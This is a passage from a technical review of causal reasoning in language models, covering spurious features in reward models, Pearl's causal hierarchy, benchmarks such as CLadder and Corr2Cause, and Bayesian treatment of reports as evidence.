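Kaushik and colleagues suggest calling a feature spurious if intervening on it would not change the label. By that definition, length is not spurious if padding an answer raises its rating. Length is then a cause of the rating, which is why the causal diagram in Wang and colleagues' paper has an arrow from one to the other. Someone has to decide that the ratings are a flawed record of quality and choose to remove the effect of length, just as someone has to choose to remove the effect of sex from the biased recruiters' decisions. Veitch and colleagues say that the analyst has to make this judgement and that it depends on the use. Wang and colleagues add in a footnote that "true" in their paper means what the user believes to be true, so even a successful correction would not make the ratings factually accurate.

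Some methods try not to name the unwanted features. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's representation into a part that predicts ratings and a part that does not, and compute the reward only from the predictive part. They report better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But if raters favour long answers, length helps predict their ratings, and the training objective doesn't mark it as unwanted. The method compresses the predictive part, which may remove weak cues, but a strong and consistent bias could well survive.

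Automatic searches can at least suggest possible shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, checks whether the classifier relies on them, and builds balanced training groups without human annotation. Its check can show that a classifier uses a feature, but not that using the feature is wrong.

In Crome, the language model makes this decision when it lists the qualities of a good answer. Its rewrites may also change more than the intended quality. If it tends to write more confidently when it improves factual accuracy, the reward model can learn to reward confidence. A habit that appears in all its rewrites is less of a problem, because the rewrites are sometimes the better answer in a pair and sometimes the worse one, so the effects may cancel. The tie-labelled pairs offer some protection against habits that appear only in improved answers, provided that what the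 reward model learns from irrelevant answers carries over to relevant ones.

Human editors also leave traces in the text, and BERT could distinguish the original film reviews from the edited ones 77% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues also found that asking a language model to paraphrase an answer could accidentally change its content.

Srivastava and colleagues tested how much the editor matters by replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model. Crome still beat RRM on RewardBench, but its lead fell from 5.3 points to 2.6, and it did worse than RRM on difficult chat. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method contributes something beyond the editor's knowledge. That is plausible, but the experiment compares only two editors, which may share biases. If the edits from both conflate confidence with accuracy, comparing the two won't reveal the problem. Detecting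 it would require people to check the edited pairs, or a test where confident answers are wrong.

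## What can text alone reveal about causes?

Edited reviews show a model the results of a deliberate change. But a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote for their own reasons, and its developers can't go back and change what led to that text. How much it can learn about causes therefore depends on how much anyone can infer about the effects of interventions without carrying them out.

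### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the facts on one of Pearl's three levels (observation, intervention and counterfactuals) almost never determine all the facts on a higher one. Let M be the structural causal model that produced the data. Observations would settle the effects of interventions if every other model M′ with the same observed frequencies,

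P(v) under M′ = P(v) under M, for all values v of the recorded variables,

also gave the same results for every intervention:

P(y | do(x)) under M′ = P(y | do(x)) under M.

For any causal model, there is another that fits the observations equally well but disagrees about the effect of some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes this as essentially saying that correlation never implies causation without assumptions. The causal hierarchy theorem includes the word "almost" only because the step from interventions to counterfactuals has exceptions. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

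Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment X and recovery Y, where two fair coin flips, U₁ and U₂, represent everything else about a patient.

- **No effect.** X = U₁ and Y = U₂, so treatment has nothing to do with recovery.
- **Hidden benefit.** Doctors treat a patient if the two coins match. The patient recovers if U₁ is 1, or if U₂ is 1 and the patient gets the treatment.

Both models produce the same records, with a quarter of patients in each of four groups. They differ in what would happen if everyone got the treatment.

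| Group in the records | Share | Recovers under do(X = 1), no effect | Recovers under do(X = 1), hidden benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 25% | yes | yes |
| Treated, did not recover | 25% | no | no |
| Untreated, recovered | 25% | yes | yes |
| Untreated, did not recover | 25% | no | yes |

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is therefore 3/4 in the hidden-benefit model and 1/2 in the other. In the hidden-benefit model, the patients in the last row would recover if treated, but their coins never match, so no doctor ever treats them. The records show a 50% recovery rate with or without treatment, however many patients they cover. A randomised trial would reveal the benefit because it would treat some of the patients in the last row.

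Passive data can leave out a lot of information about causes. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) constructs systems in which all the variables are on together half the time and off together the other half. One such system has 21 variables, with 100 possible links between two groups of ten. Every pattern of links produces the same observations, so passive data can't show which of the 100 links exist. Ten experiments, each switching off one variable in the first group, would determine this for all 100.

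Emadi designed these systems as hard cases, but also shows how much the right assumptions can help. If there are no hidden confounders and every combination of values can occur, observations and a correct diagram of which variables directly affect which are enough to work out the effects of interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues likewise warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. Someone who knows the subject can supply the diagram and describe it in ordinary sentences.

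### Does the theorem apply to language models?

Pearl (2018) presents seven tasks that he considers beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. In another passage from that year, which Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, quote, he argues that the choice of training objective makes no difference. A system that optimises some property of its data, without reference to the world outside them, stays on the first level. Applied to language models, the argument has four steps:

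1. Observational data do not determine what interventions would do.
2. A language model learns only from passive data, meaning data that it had no part in producing.
3. Passive data are observational.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn what causes what.

The theorem establishes the claim about observational data, but it concerns a learner without causal assumptions and rules out only a complete answer. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that, with arguably mild assumptions, a learner can often discover parts of the causal diagram from observations.

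Language models learn only passively during the longest stage of training, in which they predict the next words of existing text. Lampinen and colleagues note that many developers then train the model further on people's reactions to its answers. This lets the model intervene, but mostly in conversations, so it can learn which answers people like but not whether a drug works. A model that uses tools can also act and observe the results.

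The weakest step is inferring that passive data are observational. Data are passive if the learner did not choose what to do, and observational if nobody intervened. A report of a randomised trial is passive for its readers, but its data come from an intervention and, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, do not become observational just because we read the paper instead of writing it. In the example above, one true sentence would rule out the no-effect model if it reported that 75% of patients recovered in a large trial that assigned the treatment at random.

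### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn to discover causes by imitating recorded experiments. Their simulated world had five variables, A to E, with new causal links in each episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and observed the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to set. The network learned to predict the expert's actions but took none of its own during training.

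In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the network had to do its own experiments. It still came close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the optimal ones significantly better than four simpler strategies did, including two that used only correlations. The network must have learned a procedure for finding links, because its training data contained no link from D to E for it to repeat.

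The procedure only helps a system that can carry it out. The network performed much worse when the researchers removed the experiments from both training and testing. Observing the variables without intervening helped, but far less than experimenting. The network also needed varied examples. The researchers trained it on 1,277 possible arrangements of links. It did less well in the test when trained on 428, and poorly when trained on 195.

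In a second simulated world, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards gave no clue about which feature mattered. The researchers also trained the networks to predict written explanations that mentioned a particular feature, such as shape or texture, and the networks later chose objects by that feature. Explanations in ordinary text might settle similar ambiguities for a language model, but nothing in the confounded data could have corrected a false explanation.

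The last test used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example games in which a player changed an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which feature earned a reward. The examples rewarded only two of these features, and the test rewarded the third. Chinchilla succeeded with the new feature when the examples included explanations or written reasoning, but not when they included neither. The researchers had picked the best of ten prompts for each condition, which favoured the model. When the player in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, Chinchilla did much worse in the test where texture was the new feature.

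These results refute the claim that passive training rules out causal learning in principle. They are less relevant to a chatbot answering a question about a drug, because it can't run a trial and must rely on what people have written. The simulated worlds also had few variables and no feedback loops. The expert's records always contained the experiments needed to find the answer, whereas most writing about causes is much less complete.

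### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that text contains causal knowledge but argue that language models merely recite it. They contrast learning that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and inferring the relation with learning it by reading Wikipedia. A language model learns in the second way, which they argue falls short of what we mean by understanding.

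They describe text as a possible loophole in the hierarchy theorem, because the causal assumptions the theorem requires may themselves appear in the data. In one of their examples, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, a fair coin flip determines whether a country is wealthy. A wealthy country then has high chocolate consumption if a second coin comes up heads, and many laureates if a third one does. Countries that are not wealthy have neither.

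A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Making every country eat more chocolate would leave the share at a quarter:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1/2, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1) = 1/4.

Data on chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates alone could not show whether making a country eat more chocolate would win it more prizes. But a reader could learn the answer from the sentence "wealth affects both, and neither affects the other". Reading that sentence is an observation about text, yet it answers a question about an intervention on countries. Zečević and colleagues therefore introduce a meta structural causal model, whose observational data contain answers to interventional questions about some other model.

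If many pages about mountains state that higher places are colder because of their altitude, questions about altitude and temperature become correlated with the right answer in the training text, and ordinary training rewards a model for learning that correlation. Zečević and colleagues call this a correlation of causal facts. They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimised the training error.

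They acknowledge that this is hard to verify, because one would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the training data and show that the correct answers were also the best ones for reducing the training error. They consider both tasks infeasible or extremely difficult, so their experiments test only whether models answer correctly, which does not show whether the models inferred the answers or recited them.

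The conjecture also seems too strong. A model might be trained on one text stating that a drug lowers blood pressure and another stating that lower blood pressure prevents strokes, and combine them to predict that the drug prevents strokes, even if nobody has written that down. Lampinen and colleagues reject the idea that language models can only repeat causal structures from their training data, though their best evidence comes from a network that could run its own experiments. To tell whether a model is inferring or reciting, researchers need questions whose answers are not in its training text. Some benchmarks and controlled training runs try to provide them.

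Recitation offers no defence against biased data, since a model that repeats causal claims will repeat the false ones too. It may still be good enough for someone who only wants a correct answer. People also learn most causal facts by reading, and Zečević and colleagues say that it doesn't matter where a model's causal fact comes from, as long as the fact is right.

### What truthful statements can teach

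A report of an experiment is useful only to a learner that can work out what the report means. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies how much meaning a learner could extract from truthful statements alone. In the paper's model, an assertion is a statement that two expressions have the same value in some context, as when a programmer writes a test that x equals 3. The learner can ask about any two expressions in any context and always gets a correct answer. To succeed, it has to represent each expression in a way that lets it tell which expressions are equal in any context.

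If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic, a learner can find out whether two expressions are equal by asking a finite number of questions. To represent "2+6", the learner asks whether it equals each possible string, shortest first, and stops at the first match, "8". The same search for "5+3" also ends at "8", so the learner knows that the two expressions are equal.

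This can fail if the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a set of programs that each contain a known number n and check whether n is less than a secret number M, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about values of n up to 1,000, and n was less than M every time. M could be infinite, so that the check always succeeds, or it could be 1,001, so that the check fails from n = 1,001 onwards. However many questions the learner asks, it can't tell whether the check fails for some larger n.

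This limit applies to any algorithm, but it concerns the demanding standard of making no mistakes in any of infinitely many contexts. If n could not exceed a million, the learner could find all it needs about M in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural language, although they expect it to be harder to learn than code.

Merrill and colleagues suppose that people tend to assert what is true, so the frequencies of sentences in a very large body of text could provide the same information as a perfectly reliable source that answers every question, which real text lacks. This assumption matters for biased data because it would fail if people consistently made the same mistake. If most writers used "causes" for any two things that occur together, a learner could master their use of the word without learning what an intervention would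 do.

### How writing distorts the evidence

Even truthful writers choose what to write about, and they often choose the unusual. Suppose a treatment does nothing, so 500 of 1,000 treated patients recover, and so do 500 of 1,000 untreated ones. A recovery after treatment makes a good story, and one in ten of those patients writes about it. Only one in a hundred of the other patients writes about what happened to them, whether they recovered or not. Readers will then find 50 recoveries among the 55 treated patients who wrote (91%) and 5 among the 10 untreated ones (50%), which makes a useless treatment look very effective even though every story is true.

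This is selective recording, as with the lost hospital files. A learner given the rate at which each group writes could divide by it to recover the true figures. But the text contains no record of the patients who wrote nothing, so the rates would have to come from a separate source, such as a hospital register.

Writers also repeat one another. Ten articles based on one press release are ten training examples but only one piece of evidence. Working out who copied whom is a causal problem, and it fits one of Emadi's constructions, in which every variable except one copies another and all the copying leads back to a single source. If three websites always carry the same stories, there are nine possible patterns of direct copying, and with ten websites there are a billion. Counting how often the stories appear together cannot distinguish between these patterns. Publication dates can help, because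 a copy cannot appear before its original. A correction can also help, if the websites that copy from the corrected page change and the others don't.

The wording of a false causal claim may give no sign that it is false. For example, a newspaper may report that coffee lengthens life when the study found only that coffee drinkers live longer. Zečević and colleagues note that a model trained on such claims will learn false ones along with true ones, which could explain why its answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Details about the study, such as whether the researchers assigned people to drink coffee or only asked about their habits, can help a reader judge the claim. To use those details, a system has to weigh the newspaper's claim as evidence instead of accepting it as fact.

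True causal claims often come without numbers. "The drug can cause nausea" is true whether it does so in one patient in ten or one in 100,000. In the chocolate example, the sentence about wealth is enough to show that eating more chocolate would not produce more laureates, but the figure of a quarter has to come from data on countries. Emadi's result about causal diagrams also requires both the diagram and the observed frequencies. A model trained only on verbal claims may therefore correctly predict that a treatment works but not how well, and doctors usually need to know both before prescribing it.

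## Do language models infer causes or repeat causal claims?

A chatbot that correctly answers that smoking causes lung cancer may be repeating a claim found in many texts. Researchers have tried several ways to rule this out.

### Questions that memory cannot answer

One way to test whether a model infers causes or repeats causal claims is to invent the variables, so that remembered facts don't help. *Think Fast* (2026) includes problems about fictional systems, with every rule given in the prompt. In one of them, a substance called Dextranol becomes active when another, Rexvultane, is toxic. Rexvultane is dormant at the start, and the model has to name the single change that would make Dextranol active. Harder problems involve longer chains of rules.

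Researchers can also keep familiar variables and change the relations between them. For example, a prompt might describe an imaginary population in which smoking protects the lungs. A model can get the effect of smoking right if it uses the prompt's description, but will get it wrong if it repeats claims from its training data.

A third approach tests models on facts newer than their training data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) built a test called CausalProbe 2024 from recent texts and attributed the models' lower scores mainly to the texts being new. But new questions can be harder for other reasons. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on causal relations from texts in their training data than on those from unseen texts, though it notes that a model may need to see a text more than 100 times to memorise it reliably.

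Well-known causal diagrams, which researchers often use as tests, have the opposite problem. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) gave models part of such a diagram and asked them to fill in the rest. Based on the results, it questions whether these diagrams are a valid test of causal reasoning.

### The first results

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported in *Causal reasoning and large language models* (2023) that GPT models did well on commonsense causal tasks, such as identifying which of two familiar things causes the other. Repeating causal claims from their training text works best on questions like these. The models did much worse on two tests from the same year that tried to rule out such repetition.

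CLadder, by Jin, Chen and colleagues, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions from causal models. A typical question describes which variables affect which, gives some probabilities, and asks whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels, and some versions use nonsense words or relations that contradict common sense. The first language models tested scored only slightly above chance.

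*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test in which a model must decide whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations. Suppose A, B and C are all correlated, but A and C are unrelated among cases with the same value of B. If there are no hidden confounders, three causal diagrams fit: A causes B, which causes C; C causes B, which causes A; or B causes both. The claim "A causes B" is true only in the first, so it doesn't follow. Suppose instead that A and C are unrelated overall, but each is correlated with B. Then the only diagram that fits is one in which A and C both cause B, so the claim follows.

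Only about 15% of the claims in Corr2Cause are valid, so a model can reach about 85% accuracy by rejecting every claim. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that were valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepted. GPT-4 scored 29, compared with 20 for random guessing. Smaller models did far better after training on Corr2Cause examples, but their scores dropped when the researchers reworded the questions, in one case from 95 to 55.

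### Reasoning models and a possible shortcut

Scores rose sharply with reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested two of them on Corr2Cause in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*. DeepSeek-R1 scored 65 and OpenAI's o3-mini 66. When the researchers divided the task into four separate prompts, the scores rose to 80 and 84.

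The prompts spelled out the steps of a standard algorithm for finding causal diagrams, so we can't compare these scores directly with GPT-4's score of 29. The results show that the models could carry out a causal method in words, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) reported that three reasoning models correctly answered 89% to 92% of a sample of 100 CLadder questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder program and compared language models with a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. The random forest received only surface features of each question, such as its length, certain words, and which of the first two probabilities was larger. The last column of the table covers questions in which fixed rules, rather than probabilities, determine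 what would have happened.

| Model | All questions | Counterfactuals with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |

The random forest did well because the program leaves patterns in its questions. Many questions about the effect of a treatment give the recovery rates with and without it, and comparing those two numbers is nearly always enough to answer them. For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question contains the word "not".

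CLadder examples have been public since 2023, and Clarke and colleagues think newer models have probably learned such patterns from them. Four open models that had probably seen few or no CLadder examples scored between 52% and 64%, and all four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 of them.

Clarke and colleagues also found that deleting the causal diagram, the background conditions or both from the questions lowered the accuracy of five recent models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Irrelevant words also affected GPT-5.2's answers. It went from always right to almost always wrong on one question when "hard-working" became "working".

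This is good evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't establish that a model reasons causally, but it doesn't show that the models never reason. If a question lists recovery rates by treatment and severity, along with the share of severe cases, it is possible to guess the adjustment formula from those numbers even without a diagram. The random forest also did no better than guessing on counterfactuals with fixed rules, where the best reasoning models were right more than 90% of the time. Those models may have found a subtler pattern, but the surface features in this experiment don't explain their success.

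Reciting facts about the world is an even less likely explanation. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on CLadder questions that contradict common sense and 94.2% on the easy ones.

The models did no better than guessing on *CounterBench* (2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions about abstract variables. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' success on CLadder does not carry over to similar problems. But in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026), Dai, Liu and colleagues classify CounterBench's questions as ambiguous and report ambiguous or incomplete questions in CLadder too. Since models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol all scored about 50% on CounterBench, faulty questions may be part of the reason.

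### Tests built from new causal models

Dai and colleagues found that 58% of the intervention and counterfactual questions they generated could be answered with a shortcut. For example, if nothing affects both treatment and recovery, P(R | do(T = treated)) equals P(R | T = treated), so a model that confuses the two will still be right. They filtered out many such questions. The resulting test has 18 types of question and mostly requires calculating probabilities. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46% on it.

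*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) tested interventions and counterfactuals separately, using computer programs as causal models. In the counterfactual version, a variable is hidden, and the language model has to infer it from what the program did before working out what would have happened with a different input. The interventional version reveals the variable. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were almost perfect on interventions in code but scored less than half on counterfactuals. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended counterfactuals. All were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios.

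*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is the most demanding of these recent tests. Each problem presents a new structural causal model as a story and a table of data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and unmeasured soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The language model can write and run programs to analyse the data. If the story and data don't determine the effect, the correct response is to decline to give one.

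All twelve models recovered the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly. Changing the story and the variable names while keeping the problem the same made little difference, so the answers did not seem to depend on recognising particular causal pairs. The models differed much more in judging whether the data could determine an effect. On the harder of two exams, scores on the right-or-wrong questions ranged from 47% for Gemma 4 26B to 90% for GPT-6 Astra.

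The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be determined when it could not, usually because the problem contained an instrument. The subsidy is an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation. An instrument is enough to determine the effect if all the relations are linear, but the diagram does not show whether they are. Some models answered nearly every solvable question correctly but declined to answer only about half of the unsolvable ones. All of them gave 95% confidence intervals that missed the true value too often, mostly because the intervals were too narrow.

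These results are evidence against the view that language models can only recite causal facts, since the stories and data were new. But the stories stated which variables affect which. If the irrigation story had falsely stated that permeability does not affect erosion, a model that reasoned perfectly from it would have got the effect wrong.

### When correlations and experiments disagree

A prompt can also contain conflicting evidence, such as patient records in which a drug looks harmful and a trial in which it helps. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) studied this conflict using small language models trained from scratch on numbers from simulated worlds.

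In each of the 50 test worlds, a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X increased Y. This is a version of Simpson's paradox. A simpler example has a hidden variable Z and a noise term U, both with variance 1:

- X = Z + U
- Y = X − 3Z

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. But the covariance of X and Y is 2 − 3 = −1, so people who only observe the two will see Y fall as X rises.

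The main model had 25.7 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It read a few records from a world and then predicted Y under do(X = x) for five values of x. Xun fitted a line through the five predictions and counted an upward slope as correct, a downward slope as a reversal, and a nearly level slope as flat.

Xun varied the interventional share of the model's training data from zero to 100%, while giving the model only observational records in the prompt. The percentage of worlds with the correct sign showed no upward trend as that share increased. It was 50% without interventional training data, which Xun attributes to chance, and 40% when all the training data were interventional. More interventional data made the slopes steeper, but the average slope still had the wrong sign.

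Xun then trained separate models entirely on interventional questions, each with a different kind of record in the prompt.

| Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are about what chance would produce. Each record contains noise, and Xun calculated that even a perfect reader of the interventional records would get the sign wrong about 9% of the time.

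The mixed-record model had learned to use interventional records, but the observational ones interfered. When Xun deleted the observational records at test time, without retraining, the model gave the correct sign in seven of nine worlds. Doubling the interventional records while keeping the observational ones did not help.

A larger experiment gave the model four interventional records and varied the number of observational records alongside them. The model was correct in 31 of 37 worlds with one observational record, 22 with two, and 17 with four. In another comparison, on 33 worlds, replacing the values in the observational records with zeros raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 25. The format of the records stayed the same, so their content must have caused many of the errors.

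Xun's explanation is that the correlation gave the right direction for most training questions, because only a small share of the variable pairs in each world were confounded. The training objective therefore rewarded relying on correlation, even though every question was about an intervention. A network learns to recognise cows by the grass through the same kind of shortcut.

Xun repeated the comparison with models of 0.93 billion parameters. With mixed records, the larger model reversed the effect in 14 of the 44 worlds where it gave a readable answer (32%). With interventional records only, it did so in 3 of 50 (6%). Reversals were still more common with mixed records, but the larger models were worse at the task overall. With interventional records only, the model was correct in 14 worlds and flat in 33. Xun could not tell whether the poor performance came from the training settings or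 from too little training.

A further test on causal models from CLadder showed that the models had learned another shortcut. They tended to predict increases because all the effects in their training worlds were positive. In 27 CLadder worlds with a negative effect, the model trained on interventional records gave the wrong sign in 24 and the model trained on mixed records in 25. Some of the 41 correct answers in the table may therefore reflect this tendency. Xun then retrained the models on worlds with effects in both directions. On similar worlds, the interventional-only model now inferred the direction from the records quite well, though it still tended to predict increases on CLadder. The mixed-record model's predictions became almost flat on similar worlds, so observational records still interfered with learning but no longer reversed the answer.

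This single-author preprint used synthetic data and small models that had never been trained on ordinary text. Unlike these models, a large chatbot can recognise a description of a randomised study and may have learned from text why randomisation matters. The experiment does show that having data from interventions is not enough to make a model favour them over correlations. A separate test would be needed to show whether current chatbots make the same mistake when a prompt contains both a trial and a misleading survey.

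### Knowing how common things are

CLadder and CausalDS supply the numbers a model needs, but people who ask a chatbot about a drug often leave them out, so the chatbot has to rely on what it learned in training. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know such numbers, using ten sources of US statistics on subjects including health, income, education and crime.

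One question was whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. For open models, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the survey figures. They also asked models directly for the probability. A score of 0 meant the model was no better than a rule that uses no information about the subject, such as giving every answer the same probability. A score of 100 meant its error was no larger than the survey's sampling error.

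When the researchers used the probabilities of the answers, the best models averaged 22 on questions about one characteristic, such as age, and 17 on questions that combined several. Asking the models directly gave better results, with averages of 41 and 33.

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a subset of the questions, but still poorly. A rule that gives everybody the population average would score 46 there. Measured against that rule, every model would score close to zero, so the models seem to contain little information about how rates differ between groups. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on the 11 tasks where it had scored zero. Plečko and colleagues did not test any of the 2026 models, which may contain more of it or search better.

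Plečko and colleagues argue that these gaps make causal answers unreliable too. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observed frequencies cannot answer causal questions without causal assumptions. They add that the frequencies are still needed, so a model with the right causal diagram but the wrong frequencies has no guarantee of a correct answer. This is a theoretical argument, since they did not test any causal answers.

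Using the wrong frequencies can change the size of an estimated average effect, and sometimes its sign. In the hospital example from the first section, treatment helped mild patients by 5 points and severe patients by 10, and half the patients had mild cases, so the average effect was 7.5 points. A model that wrongly assumed 80% mild cases would calculate 6 points, which is close enough for many purposes. If the treatment instead harmed mild patients by 5 points and still helped severe ones by 10, the true average effect would be a gain of 2.5 points, but the model would calculate a loss of 2.

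The argument is weaker for a model that has access to a report of a suitable randomised trial. If the trial enrolled the same kinds of patients, the report gives the average effect directly, so the model does not need data on how many cases are mild, though it still needs evidence that the report is true.

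## How can a statement be modelled as evidence rather than fact?

A system can model a statement as evidence by treating it as an effect and reasoning back to its possible causes. These include the fact itself, what the speaker knew, what the speaker wanted people to believe, and what other people had already said. For example, a system judging whether a report of a drug trial is true should reason this way rather than count the web pages that repeat the report, because repetition is a poor guide to truth.

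### Reasoning from reports to facts

Suppose three newspapers report that a new drug damages the liver. In a structural causal model, each report has its own equation, and whether the drug really damages the liver is a latent variable that appears in all three. Say that each newspaper has a 70% chance of finding out the truth, and then prints the claim only if it is true. Otherwise it guesses, and prints the claim two times in three. The chance that a newspaper prints the claim is then

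- 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 if the claim is true, and
- 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 if the claim is false.

Suppose also that 30% of similar drugs damage the liver, so the prior probability is 0.3 and the prior odds are 3 to 7. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading the reports:

new odds = prior odds × P(reports | true) / P(reports | false).

Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Three of them raise the odds to about 39 to 1, a probability of 0.975. The same three reports can be much weaker evidence if they are not independent.

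| How the reports came about | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three newspapers investigated independently | 91 | 0.975 |
| Two newspapers each had a 50% chance of simply copying the first | 11.3 | 0.83 |
| Two newspapers copied the first | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| All three would have printed the claim anyway | 1 | 0.30 |

A copy adds no evidence because it would have appeared whether or not the original was true. In the last row, a competitor might have paid all three newspapers to print the claim, so the reports are not evidence about the drug.

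A newspaper's silence can also be evidence. If a newspaper looked into the claim and didn't print it, the odds that the claim is true fall by a factor of eight (0.1/0.8), so after two reports and one silence the probability is only 0.52. But a learner can use this only if it knows the newspaper looked into the claim, which text rarely records.

Usually the learner also doesn't know whether the sources had a common motive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a competitor paid every newspaper to print the claim, and otherwise they all investigated independently. Three reports then give a 0.75 probability that the claim is true, instead of 0.975. If ten newspapers all print the claim, the probability drops to 0.64, and with a hundred it falls back to 0.30. Independent newspapers that each miss a true story one time in ten would almost never all agree, so a hundred matching reports suggest that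 the newspapers were paid.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

These calculations took the newspapers' reliability as given. Usually we know neither how reliable the sources are nor which claims are true, though knowing either would let us estimate the other. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate both at once. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Researchers now use the method mostly for crowdsourcing, where several paid workers label the same items, and *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) calls it the dominant model for that purpose.

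The model gives each claim a hidden true answer and each source its own error rates, which may differ between true and false claims. Its main assumption is that the sources' answers are independent of one another given the true answer.

For a simple example, take three sources, A, B and C, that judge 1,000 claims, half of them true. They are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and equally accurate on true and false claims. The learner doesn't know these accuracies and sees only the answers, which with average luck look like this:

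| Pattern of answers | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 510 |
| A and B agree, C differs | 230 |
| A and C agree, B differs | 150 |
| B and C agree, A differs | 110 |

The learner then proceeds in four steps:

1. Guess the truth of each claim. The usual starting point is the majority answer, which *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes as a natural choice.
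2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each source agrees with them. This gives accuracies of 89% for A, 85% for B and 77% for C.
3. Use these accuracies and Bayes' rule to work out a probability for each claim. For the 110 claims on which B and C contradict A, the probability that A is right comes to 30%. The majority vote had treated A as simply wrong.
4. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each claim in proportion to these probabilities. They become 88%, 82% and 72%. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing.

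The estimates approach the true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. With those accuracies, A has a 49% chance of being right when B and C both contradict it, so taking the majority answer as fact would be badly overconfident for these 110 claims.

This procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models with latent variables. It can help a lot when many sources are worthless. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most of the workers are spammers. Majority voting fails in this case no matter how many workers are added, while the error of the Dawid and Skene method shrinks exponentially with the number of workers. The method can give a spammer's answers almost no weight, because those answers are equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

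### What the method needs

In this simple version, we can also find the accuracies directly. Give each source a score s, equal to the share of its answers that are right minus the share that are wrong. A's score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For any two sources, the share of claims on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their scores. From the table, that difference is 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Therefore

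s(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so A's score is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%.

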